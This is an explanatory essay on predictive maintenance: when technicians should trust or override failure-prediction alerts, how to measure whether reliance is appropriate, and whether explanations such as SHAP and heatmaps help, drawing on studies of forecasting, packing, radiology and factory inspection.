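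The grades have to reflect how probable a fault is. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) used green, yellow and red alarms with sounds of matching urgency, but reports that an alarm's criticality had only a modest effect on response rates. The model also has to be able to tell the grades apart. On average, the Scania model correctly identified 25% of each of the five classes, compared with 20% for guessing, and it put 93% of its warnings in the top class. Printing those classes in five colours would make the list look more informative than it is. A workshop with time for ten checks might do better to ignore the classes and check the ten trucks with the highest risk scores, provided that the scores distinguish between trucks within the top class.

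Alert thresholds can also vary by role. Topan and colleagues wanted early, imprecise warnings for ASML's spare parts because ordering a part costs little if the company can return it. A planner could receive those warnings at a low risk level, while technicians could get an alert only once the risk justified an inspection. The company could then order parts early without sending technicians to inspect healthy machines.

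## When is overriding the better decision?

The model can use only the data it receives, however carefully a plant sets its alert thresholds. Technicians often have private information, meaning facts that the model lacks. For example, a technician may have changed the bearing yesterday, or know that the pump is handling a thicker liquid than usual this week. A technician may also notice that a sensor has come loose, or that the pump is a new type that wasn't in the training data. An oil leak can be a reason to stop a machine even when there is no alert.

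### How one fact can reverse the right decision

In the example with 1,000 pumps, 18 of the 67 alerts were correct, and a repair was worthwhile when the risk of a breakdown was above 10%. Suppose 21 of the flagged pumps have a loose sensor, and 20 of those alerts are false. A technician who finds a loose sensor knows the risk is about 5% instead of 27%, and should tighten the sensor and leave the pump running. Skipping all 21 repairs saves $42,000 and leads to one breakdown, which costs $20,000. The other 46 alerts also become more believable, since 17 of them (37%) are correct.

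Evidence of this kind changes the odds of failure, which are the probability that the pump fails divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds with the evidence = odds without it × k

Here k is how many times as common the evidence is among flagged pumps that will fail as among those that won't. A flagged pump's odds of failing are 18 to 49, and the 10% repair threshold corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Closing the alert is therefore justified only if k is below about 0.3, which means the evidence is more than three times as common among false alarms as among correct alerts. The loose sensor is about seven times as common among false alarms, so it justifies closing the alert.

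Stopping a pump that has no alert requires much stronger evidence. Only two of the 933 pumps without an alert will fail, so a repair is justified only by a sign about 52 times as common in failing pumps as in sound ones. A pool of oil might qualify. A feeling that the pump sounds a bit different probably wouldn't, but it could still justify an inspection. If an inspection costs $200 and the pump won't fail in the meantime, inspecting is worthwhile once the risk of failure passes about 1%, and a sign five times as common in failing pumps as in sound ones is enough to raise the risk that far.

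Technicians can be right to override the model even if they predict failures less accurately than it does. Someone who would do worse than the model on 95 machines out of 100 can still improve on its results by overruling it on the other five, provided they can tell which five those are. Some errors are obvious to anyone who looks. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes how retailers' unsupervised algorithms priced one textbook at $23 million and thousands of other products at a penny.

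### Seeing exceptions that aren't there

Cases that justify overriding a prediction are often not obvious, and people tend to see too many of them. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) reviews earlier experiments and reports that people often adjust statistical forecasts even when they have no extra information. One reason seems to be that they see patterns in random variation. In an experiment by Lim and O'Connor, participants kept adjusting even though the screen showed that their changes were making the forecasts worse and costing them money. A technician looking at a jagged vibration chart could easily see patterns in random variation too.

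People can also misjudge real information by counting it twice. Suppose a technician touches a flagged pump and feels strong vibration, which is four times as common in failing pumps as in sound ones. Multiplying the odds by four raises the risk from 27% to about 60%, enough to justify even an $8,000 repair. But if the alert came from a vibration sensor, nearly all the flagged pumps vibrate, so the technician has learned almost nothing. The risk is still about 27%, which is too low to justify the $8,000 repair.

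Radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and didn't allow for the overlap between those predictions and their own information, according to a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, whose abstract Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes. The researchers concluded that, unless someone can correct these errors, it is best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

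In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded too little to confident AI predictions mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information, and less because they doubted the AI. If technicians are similar, a campaign to convince them that a maintenance model is reliable may target the wrong belief.

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026), online participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time, whether or not they knew anything the algorithm didn't. As a result, they relied on the algorithm too much when they had information it lacked and too little when they didn't. This raised their prediction error by 20 to 61%.

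Suppose a model predicts that two bearings will each last 30 days, and a technician always averages the model's estimate with their own. The technician has no special information about the first bearing but would have guessed 50 days, so the average is 40, which is ten days too long if the model is right. The technician knows that the second bearing's oil line is blocked and expects that bearing to fail in four days. The average is 17 days, and the bearing will probably fail well before then. The technician should have used the model's estimate for the first bearing and ignored it for the second.

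To avoid this, a technician has to know what the model already takes into account. In a second experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, participants' errors were 25% smaller when they could see which factors the algorithm used.

### Overrides in three kinds of work

Researchers in other industries have recorded overrides and compared the results with what the software would have achieved alone. The largest such study looked at demand planners, who forecast how much of each product customers will buy. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In each company, software produced a forecast, and staff could change it based on what they knew, for instance about an upcoming sales promotion. The researchers compared both versions with actual sales.

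In three of the four companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help most, and small ones often reduced accuracy. This makes sense if planners need a definite reason to make a big change but will adjust a number by a few percent because it looks wrong. Raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it.

The 2006 version of the study gives more detail, separately for three manufacturers (of medicines, food and household products) and a retailer. The errors below are medians, as a percentage of actual sales:

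| Adjustment | Software's error | Error after adjustment | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, raised | 21.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, lowered | 25.0% | 20.9% | 20.5% |

When the retailer's staff raised a forecast, their choice of direction was no better than chance, and the typical error doubled. They had reason to be unhappy with their software, but that didn't mean they knew how to correct it. Repeating last week's sales would have been more accurate than either the software's forecasts or the adjusted ones.

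Fildes and colleagues attribute the difference between raising and lowering forecasts to optimism. In maintenance, the equivalent would be hoping that a machine will last until the next planned stop, so a plant might check overrides that keep a machine running more carefully than those that stop it. I wouldn't rely on this too heavily, though, because the truck technicians' expensive mistakes before they had the tool went the other way.

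Demand planning also differs from repair in the feedback people get. A planner adjusts a forecast, usually in a meeting, and learns the true figure within a week or a month regardless of the adjustment, but a technician who replaces a bearing never finds out how long the old one would have lasted.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a car spare parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven stocking tool in case they had information it lacked. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, but the effect depended on the product. Merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones.

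A likely reason is that the tool has little sales history to learn from when a product is new, while a merchant may know which cars are becoming popular. For an old product, the history already contains most of what the merchant knows. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a research summary based on data from another large retailer, similarly reports that managers' overrides helped when historical data were limited or conditions were very uncertain, and did harm when managers were under pressure from stakeholders or had poor incentives.

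The merchants decided which car parts to stock without seeing the cars, so their work differed from a technician's. The finding about new products probably applies to maintenance better than the 5.77% figure does. A technician's doubts should count for more with a newly installed or just rebuilt machine than with a pump type for which the model has ten years of failure data.

Warehouse packers are more like technicians in that they handle the object themselves. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied warehouses of the Chinese retail group Alibaba, where an algorithm tells workers which box to use and how to arrange the items in it. Workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and on the whole this slowed packing.

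The researchers distinguish two reasons for deviating from the algorithm. In an information deviation, the worker knows something the algorithm doesn't and has a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the worker can't or doesn't want to follow the instructions exactly, perhaps because the items fit only in one awkward arrangement, and uses a larger box instead.

Sun and colleagues then built an algorithm that predicts when workers will switch to a larger box and changes the instructions beforehand. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, switches fell from 29.5% to 23.8% and packing time fell by 4.5%. In these cases, the workers had been overriding faulty instructions. A maintenance crew that keeps postponing a certain job may likewise be reacting to a plan that allows 40 minutes for two hours' work, and have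 no opinion about the prediction.

A packer sees within seconds whether the items fit, and a wrong choice means using a slightly larger box. Technicians wait much longer to learn whether they were right, and their mistakes cost more. But they can also go and get the missing information, which the planners and merchants mostly could not do. In the example with 100 alerts, inspecting the machines promptly cost less than skipping some alerts, even when the choice of which to skip was well informed.

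Across all three kinds of work, overrides did best when the person had a specific reason that wasn't in the data, or when the software had little historical data. They did worst when the person was tinkering, hoping for a particular result, or under pressure to produce one. Some people also override better than others. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and most of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance. A ban on overrides based on that average would also stop the other 10% from using their judgment. Similarly, a plant with one very good diagnostician and nine mediocre ones would lose the good one's corrections if it banned overrides for everyone.

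### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

If people override well, a person with a model should do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 to test this. It measured differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average performances divided by the standard deviation, so that results from different tasks can be compared.

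Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The shortfall was slightly larger for decisions between set options (g = −0.27), which include most repair decisions.

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies shows both patterns with the same design and equally accurate AI:

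| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If people and the AI made errors independently, at least one of them would be right on about 95% of the bird pictures, so their 90% accuracy together means that people nearly always chose the right answer when either had it. With the hotel reviews, the AI would be right in about 69% of disagreements, and people who chose their own answer too often lost some of that benefit.

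Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. It may be enough to assume, more simply, that people lean towards their own judgement whatever the task, which would lead to worse decisions only where their judgement is weaker than the AI's.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the 2024 analysis by using AI agents to find and code experiments with generative AI, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. The update excludes simple predictive models, which would rule out most failure-prediction tools, so the 2024 analysis is the better guide to maintenance.

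The truck technicians fit the pattern. They predicted breakdowns better with the tool than without it, but not as well as the best model. This comparison does not account for any private information the technicians may have had.

This counts against second-guessing, but the experiments may make people look worse than they would be at work. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study was one session of about 30 decisions, and only ten studies told participants whether they had been right. In those ten, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), while in the rest they did slightly worse (g = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and studies with feedback may differ from the others in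 many ways. Still, a technician who opens the machine gets the kind of feedback that most of these participants lacked.

Most of the experiments also had the person and the AI answer the same question. More than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis gave the person the AI's answer and left them to make the final choice. In the 2026 update, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation too. Predictive maintenance can be divided this way. The model can narrow 1,000 pumps down to 67, which no technician could do by walking round. A technician can then find out which of those 67 are actually failing, since the model can't determine that from its sensors.

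### Following a model that is out of date

Overreliance, or following predictions that are wrong, is recorded less often than overriding, because nobody has to log a decision to follow the software. The demand forecasts show some signs of it. When the three manufacturers left a forecast unchanged, its average error was 60.5%, while repeating last month's sales would have given 37.5%. The unchanged forecasts had the lower median error (13.6% against 22.2%), so most of them were fine, but a minority were very wrong. Fildes and colleagues think staff may have failed to correct some forecasts when the latest sales figures showed that they should.

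Overreliance on a model's predictions becomes more dangerous when conditions change after training. A new lubricant, a faster production line or an ageing sensor can make healthy pumps resemble the failing pumps in the training data, or make failing pumps look healthy. The resulting loss of accuracy is called model drift.

Suppose that the line speeds up and healthy pumps now vibrate more. The model used to raise false alarms for 5% of them and now does so for 15%, and it recognises only half of the failing pumps instead of 90%:

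| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 18 | 10 |
| False alarms | 49 | 147 |
| Failures without an alert | 2 | 10 |
| Precision | 27% | 6% |

The repair threshold is still 10%, so repairing every flagged pump, which was the right decision last year, is now the wrong one. The alerts look the same on the screen as before, but the technicians' 157 repairs cost $314,000 and prevent only $200,000 in breakdown costs.

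A crew that inspects flagged pumps will soon notice that it keeps finding nothing wrong. If the crew instead replaces each seal and throws the old one away, it may not notice the false alerts for months, because the repaired pumps all run well, as most would have without the repair. The ten failures without an alert are harder to spot in advance, since nobody has a reason to visit those pumps. Second-guessing is useful here even if many individual doubts are mistaken.

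Technicians can also mistake chance variation for drift. If precision stays at 27%, the number of correct alerts out of 67 will usually fall between about 11 and 25, so one bad month is weak evidence of drift.

### Losing the ability to disagree

A good override depends on a good diagnosis, and technicians may lose the ability to diagnose faults if they seldom have to. A technician who checks only the machines with alerts, and replaces whatever part is listed on the work order, gets little practice at finding faults, and new technicians may never learn how. A plant could lose much of the value of human judgement this way without intending to. In the example with 100 alerts, the crew that skipped half of the repairs saved money only because it could tell which machines were failing.

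Vaccaro and colleagues note that their pooled estimates don't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention, and a single experimental session is far too short to find out. The truck study followed technicians for longer but never tested them again without the tool. They had little skill at reading sensor data to lose, since they had done only slightly better than chance before they had the tool. The repair records can't show whether they became worse at diagnosing an engine by ear.

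Alerts could also improve technicians' skills. A technician who opens 67 pumps chosen at random will find one or two that are about to fail. One who opens the 67 that the model flagged will find 18, along with 49 sound pumps that triggered false alarms. This gives technicians far more practice at telling failing pumps from sound ones than a routine round would, as long as they diagnose each pump before replacing anything.

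## How can anyone tell whether trust is well placed?

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the alerts are. But a plant that repairs its machines before they fail loses much of the evidence of that reliability, because a repaired pump keeps running whether or not the alert was right.

### How a correct alert turns into a false alarm

In the earlier example of 1,000 pumps, 18 of the 67 alerts were correct. Suppose technicians repair 40 of the flagged pumps, including 15 that would have failed this month.

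| | About to fail | Recorded as failed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and repaired (40) | 15 | 0 |
| Flagged and left alone (27) | 3 | 3 |
| Not flagged (933) | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 5 |

*Analysis of key flavors of event-driven predictive maintenance* (2021) describes a scoring rule under which a prediction is correct if it comes within a set period before a failure, and a false positive if it comes earlier. A successful repair prevents the failure, so the alert that prompted it cannot be scored as correct. If the plant counts the alerts for all 15 prevented failures as false alarms, its recorded precision is 3 out of 67, or 4%, when the true figure is 27%. With a repair threshold of 10%, a plant relying on these records would ignore the alerts, although repairing the pumps is the right decision. If technicians had repaired all 67 pumps, the recorded precision would have been zero.

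The breakdown records include the failures the model missed, since nobody repaired those pumps, but leave out the 15 it predicted that repairs then prevented. The model therefore seems to have caught three failures out of five, when it actually caught 18 out of 20. A technician who judges the model by the breakdowns they remember will underestimate it in the same way.

Retraining the model on these records can build in this mistake, because 15 failing pumps are labelled as healthy. Technicians probably repaired the pumps with the clearest signs of trouble, so the new model learns that those signs are harmless. It then raises fewer alerts, more pumps break down, and in the next round of training the model may learn again that the signs predict failure. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this kind of effect an outcome feedback loop. In its example, a hospital model rates a patient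 as likely to be readmitted, so staff provide follow-up care that prevents the readmission.

A model can also look better than it is. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) examines models that stay accurate after launch even though the decisions based on them do harm. Suppose a model predicts that an old gearbox will fail in three weeks, and the planner stops having it greased because it will soon be scrapped. If the gearbox fails on schedule, the prediction will look accurate even if the lack of grease caused the failure.

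Leaving the repaired machines out of the data doesn't solve the problem, because it can make parts seem to fail sooner than they do. If a plant replaces every bearing at 6,000 hours, only bearings that fail earlier have a recorded failure time. Their average life is below 6,000 hours even if most bearings would have lasted 10,000. Statisticians call the records of the replaced bearings censored, because they show only that each part lasted until its removal. *RULSurv* (2024) warns that ignoring censored records can bias estimates of the time to failure, and uses statistical methods that can include a record of "at least 6,000 hours". According to *SurvCF(t)* (2026), most maintenance datasets are heavily censored.

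Censoring also makes predictions hard to check. In *Cycling into the workshop* (2024), a study of Barcelona's shared bicycles, predicted lifetimes were close to the actual ones for parts that had failed. For parts with no recorded failure, most predictions were longer than the recorded life. A good model should produce that result, because those parts hadn't failed yet, but a far too optimistic model would produce it too.

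Even without repairs, there may be too few failures to judge a model by. *A Benchmark dataset for predictive maintenance* (Veloso et al., 2022) presents sensor data from a train's compressed-air unit that include three serious failures (two air leaks and an oil leak). A model that caught all three could still have a true detection rate as low as 29%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

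### Why the share of alerts followed says so little

It is easy to count how many alerts technicians act on. Researchers use two similar measures, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as follows:

agreement fraction = decisions that match the system / all decisions

switch fraction = decisions changed to match the system / decisions where the person first disagreed

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should. Eight of the studies used the agreement fraction, which is how often a person's final decision matches the AI's advice. Eight used the switch fraction, which is how often people who first disagree with the AI change their decision to match it. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was correct. A technician who follows every alert scores 100% on both, even when a broken sensor is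 causing false alerts.

Ordinary maintenance statistics can make the worse strategy look better. In *Rethinking Maintenance Terminology for an Industry 4.0 Future*, Hodkiewicz, Lukens and colleagues compare three identical pumps over two years, in an illustration based on company records. One gets new bearings every six months, which takes 32 hours of scheduled work and uses four sets of bearings. Another has a predictive model, which leads to two bearing replacements and 18 hours of unscheduled work. Managers often try to keep the share of unscheduled work low. By that measure the first pump does perfectly and the second very badly, although the second needed about half the labour and half the bearings.

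### Counting good acceptances and good overrides separately

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measures that do depend on whether the advice was correct. The person first decides alone, then sees the advice and decides again. Only cases where the first decision and the advice differ count, since agreement doesn't show who relied on whom. The two measures are relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

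RAIR = times the person switched to correct advice / times the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct

RSR = times the person kept a correct decision / times the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Suppose two technicians each assess the same 100 pumps, and someone later opens every pump to find out which were failing. At first, both technicians make the same judgements. They agree with the model on 60 pumps, and they are right about 50 of those. They disagree with it on the other 40.

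| | Cases | A switches to the model | B switches to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right, technician wrong | 25 | 18 | 12 |
| Model wrong, technician right | 15 | 2 | 8 |
| All disagreements | 40 | 20 | 20 |

Both technicians have an agreement fraction of 80% and a switch fraction of 50%. But A has a RAIR of 18/25 (72%) and an RSR of 13/15 (87%), while B has a RAIR of 12/25 (48%) and an RSR of 7/15 (47%). A's final answers are correct for 81 pumps and B's for 69. The model alone would have been correct for 75, and either technician alone for 65.

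Schemmer and colleagues also give the condition for a person to improve on the model's results. If CA is the number of cases in the first row and IA the number in the second, it is

RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

A corrected 13 of the model's mistakes and turned down 7 pieces of good advice, which is a net gain. B corrected 7 mistakes and turned down 13 pieces of good advice, so the plant would do better to follow the model than to let B decide.

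The two measures have to be read together. In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked online participants to spot fake hotel reviews and gave them advice that was wrong half the time. The 100 participants who got the advice without explanations had an RSR of 72%, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But their RAIR was only 30%, so they also rejected about 70% of the correct advice. Both figures are consistent with participants mostly keeping their first answer, whether the advice was right or wrong.

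First decisions are hard to collect in a plant because nobody forms an opinion about each of 1,000 pumps before the alerts arrive. A plant could ask technicians to assess a small sample of machines before they look at the screen, but Schemmer and colleagues point out that deciding alone first may change how people treat the advice. The measures also require knowing which machines were really failing, so they don't remove the problem of missing outcomes.

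### Stated risks and the cost of decisions

RAIR and RSR are also weak measures for maintenance because they treat a prediction as either right or wrong. When the repair threshold is 10%, repairing a pump with a 27% risk of failure is a good decision even if the pump turns out to be healthy, but it could count as following bad advice under these measures.

One way around this is to ask technicians how likely each pump is to be failing and compare their answers with what happened. About three in ten of the pumps they put at 30% should be failing. A plant would have to pool many answers, because with only 20 such pumps, the number failing would usually be anywhere from 2 to 10 even if the technicians were perfectly calibrated. Harris and Yellen had no stated probabilities, so they inferred technicians' beliefs from their repair choices. Good calibration isn't enough, because if 20 of 1,000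 pumps were failing, a technician who put every pump at 2% would be perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding which to open.

Another way is to compare the cost of technicians' decisions with the cost of a benchmark rule. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the difference into two losses, one from following the AI too often or too rarely and one from following it in the wrong cases.

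Their idea applies to the plant with 100 alerts, where a repair costs $2,000 and a breakdown costs $10,000. Suppose the data show that 50 of the flagged machines have a 70% risk of failure and the other 50 have a 10% risk. The threshold for repair is 20%, so the benchmark rule is to repair the 50 high-risk machines. The crew repairs only 30 machines, 20 high-risk and 10 low-risk.

| | Repairs | Expected breakdowns | Cost |
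|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rule | 50 | 5 | $150,000 |
| Best choice of 30 machines | 30 | 19 | $250,000 |
| The crew's choice | 30 | 25 | $310,000 |

The crew's decisions cost $160,000 more than the benchmark. Making too few repairs accounts for $100,000 of this, and repairing the wrong machines accounts for $60,000. More mechanics might fix the first problem but would do little for the second, which requires better information about each machine.

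The benchmark depends on accurate risk estimates. If those estimates come from records that count prevented failures as false alarms, it will recommend too few repairs. It can also underrate a technician who knows something the data don't contain. Guo and colleagues partly avoid this by giving the benchmark both the person's first judgement and the AI's.

### What questionnaires measure

Asking people how much they trust a system is much easier than any of this. The Reliance Intentions Scale, which Robatto Simard and colleagues adapted for their mining study, has ten questions about a person's willingness to rely on a system. Earlier researchers had mostly tested it on students, often with robots. The mining staff's answers had an internal consistency of 0.69, just below the customary minimum of 0.7, though nine people are too few to tell whether the questions work for maintenance experts.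 The participants' scores roughly matched their behaviour, but neither could show whether their trust was justified, because nobody assessed how good the schedules were.

Studies comparing people's stated reliance on AI with their behaviour have found a moderate correlation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they would rely on an AI system followed its advice more often (r = 0.43), but their answers accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they did so. Those who used the underlying evidence tended to report lower reliance. A technician who opens the machine to check a prediction might likewise seem distrustful on a questionnaire.

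Even an accurate trust score doesn't show whether the trust is deserved. Schemmer and colleagues found that participants with more trust were slightly better at accepting correct advice and slightly worse at rejecting wrong advice. The two groups in Johnson's experiment had the same median trust score, although one accepted more wrong advice than the other.

Trust questionnaire scores are most likely to differ from behaviour when something other than trust determines what technicians do, such as a missing part or a strict work order. A general question about trust can also hide the difference between good bearing alerts and bad seal alerts. Questionnaires are more useful for checking whether attitudes changed after an update, or for choosing which technicians to interview.

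### Recovering the missing outcome

The most direct remedy is to examine the parts that technicians remove. A part taken out early often shows some wear, and an inspector who knows about the alert may see that wear as a fault. It would be better for the inspector to grade a mix of parts from flagged machines and routine replacements without knowing which is which. If 60% of the flagged parts and 55% of the others are badly worn, the alerts are adding little. This comparison can show whether the model picks out worse parts, but not whether a particular part would have lasted until the next planned stop.

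Medicine has a similar problem. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with patients after cardiac arrest, whose treatment determines whether anyone finds out if they would have recovered. Experts judge the unseen outcomes, and the researchers evaluate those cases separately from the certain ones. A plant could do the same, recording a cracked bearing as a confirmed fault and a slightly pitted one as an expert's guess.

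Inspection also requires knowing which part was at fault. *HardwareDx* (2026), on repairs in data centres, notes that if technicians reseat several components at once, it is hard to tell which one caused the failure. The system instead learns which repairs get a failed machine working again. That wouldn't help with a pump that was running both before and after the repair.

Technicians should also record why they override an alert, preferably with their estimate of the risk and before anyone knows the outcome. The plant can then tell whether an alert was overridden because no part was in stock or because the technician suspected a loose sensor, which it can check. A log can't prove that the stated reason was the real one, and it should also include accepted alerts so the plant can compare them with the overrides. Hodkiewicz and colleagues, who drew on data from more than a hundred organisations,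 recommend a code for how staff detected each fault and a separate work type for jobs that come from predictive models. Without these, a plant can't easily tell which repairs began with a prediction.

Existing maintenance records are often too rough to show whether trust is well placed. When *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) used a language model to relabel about 16,300 records, 53% got a different verb or more detail about the component. The most common verb change was from "repair" to "replace", partly because the new labels count swapping a subcomponent as a replacement.

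Before launch, a plant can run the model silently, storing its alerts without showing them to technicians. Most flagged machines then keep running, so correct alerts are usually followed by visible failures. Technicians will still repair some of these machines for their own reasons, preventing failures that would have confirmed the alerts. The trial can't show how technicians will respond to alerts they see, and it could take years if failures are as rare as those on the train. Someone also has to decide beforehand which alerts are too dangerous to withhold.

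After launch, the plant can withhold a few alerts at random and count how many of those machines fail. This gives the cleanest estimate of precision, because chance decides which machines go without an alert. With a $2,000 repair and a $20,000 breakdown, withholding a typical pump alert costs about $3,400 on average, but only $400 if the risk is 12%, just above the threshold. The plant is also least sure what to do about these borderline alerts. However, 12 failures after 100 withheld alerts would only narrow the true risk to between about 6% and 20%. The method is unacceptable for failures with serious consequences, and Reliabilityweb's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance and Enterprise Asset Management Systems (EAM)* calls it counterproductive to let such failures happen before deciding how to manage them.

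Where experiments are too risky, statisticians can try to estimate what would have happened to each machine with more or less maintenance. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) trains a model to generate these outcomes and adds them to the real data to remove the bias caused by past maintenance decisions. This works only if the data include whatever led staff to maintain some machines more than others. If a technician repaired a pump because of a noise that no sensor recorded, the generated outcome for that pump is likely to be wrong.

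## Do explanations help technicians decide when to follow a prediction?

Explanations are the usual remedy for distrust, and Pashami and colleagues made their claim about second-guessing as part of a case for them.

An explanation can make people less likely to reject correct predictions and less likely to follow wrong ones. It can also reduce one of these errors while increasing the other. You can't tell from a higher trust score which of these has happened, so the most important experiments are those that recorded people's decisions.

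### What an explanation of a bearing alert can contain

Suppose a model flags a pump bearing as having a 40% risk of failure this month, compared with an average of 2% for such pumps.

Feature attribution divides this prediction among the sensor readings. A widely used method called SHAP does it with an idea from game theory. It calculates how much the predicted risk changes when the model receives a particular reading, and averages this change over all the orders in which the readings could arrive. (Typical values stand in for the readings that have yet to arrive.) Say only vibration and temperature matter:

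| Readings the model has | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2% |
| Vibration only | 20% |
| Temperature only | 6% |
| Both | 40% |

Vibration adds 18 points if it arrives first and 34 if it arrives second, so its share is

½ × (20 − 2) + ½ × (40 − 6) = 26 points

The same method gives temperature a share of 12 points, and the two shares plus the 2% average add up to 40%. The technician would see a chart with a long bar for vibration and a shorter one for temperature. The chart shows how the model reached its number but doesn't identify what is wrong with the bearing, since a loose vibration sensor could produce the same two bars.

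A heatmap colours the parts of an image or signal that influenced the model most. For a bearing, the signal could be a vibration spectrum, which shows how strongly the pump vibrates at each frequency. A damaged spot on the bearing's fixed outer ring causes a small knock whenever a ball rolls over it. In a simple bearing, the number of knocks per second is

f = (n / 2) × r × (1 − d / D)

where n is the number of balls, r the shaft speed in turns per second, d the diameter of a ball and D the diameter of the circle on which the balls' centres lie. With eight balls, 20 turns per second and d/D = 0.2, that makes 64 knocks per second. For damage on the inner ring the minus sign becomes a plus, which gives 96. A bright band at 64 hertz therefore points to the outer ring. A bright band at 50 hertz, in a country where the mains supply has that frequency, would suggest that the model has picked up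 electrical interference.

A counterfactual is a small change in the readings that would have prevented the alert, such as a vibration of 4 mm/s instead of 7. *Explainable Anomaly Detection* (2024) presents counterfactuals for machinery as a what-if analysis. They are easy to mistake for repair instructions. A technician who moves the sensor to a quieter spot may lower the reading to 4 mm/s, but the bearing will be just as worn.

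Two other kinds of explanation are closer to how technicians talk about machines. A contrastive explanation gives the reason for one diagnosis over another. Here the reason might be that the vibration peaks at 64 hertz, while a misaligned shaft would usually cause peaks at 20 or 40 hertz, once or twice the shaft speed. A normative explanation compares a reading with its normal range.

| Explanation | What the technician sees | Question it helps with |
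|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Vibration added 26 points, temperature 12 | Why is there an alert? |
| Heatmap | A bright band at 64 hertz | Where is the fault? |
| Normal range | 7 mm/s, normally 2 to 3 | How bad is it? |
| Contrast | Outer ring damage, not a misaligned shaft | Which job does the pump need? |
| Counterfactual | No alert at 4 mm/s | How far is the pump from the alert limit? |

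None of these includes the costs, so the technician still has to work out whether the risk is above the repair threshold.

### Factory workers with and without heatmaps

The most convincing result with industrial staff comes from quality inspection. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, had 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspect 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. The workers had nearly 14 years of experience on average and knew the products. Next to each board they saw a picture of a faultless one and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100. They knew a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect.

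They then ran a similar experiment online with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of sound cases that people passed and the share of defective cases that they caught.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions overridden | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
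| Wrong predictions accepted | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

In the factory, workers with heatmaps made fewer errors of both kinds. Workers without them overrode correct predictions more than four times as often. (Senoner and colleagues write "3.6 times more likely", which counts only the excess.) Both groups took about five seconds per board, so the heatmaps didn't slow the work.

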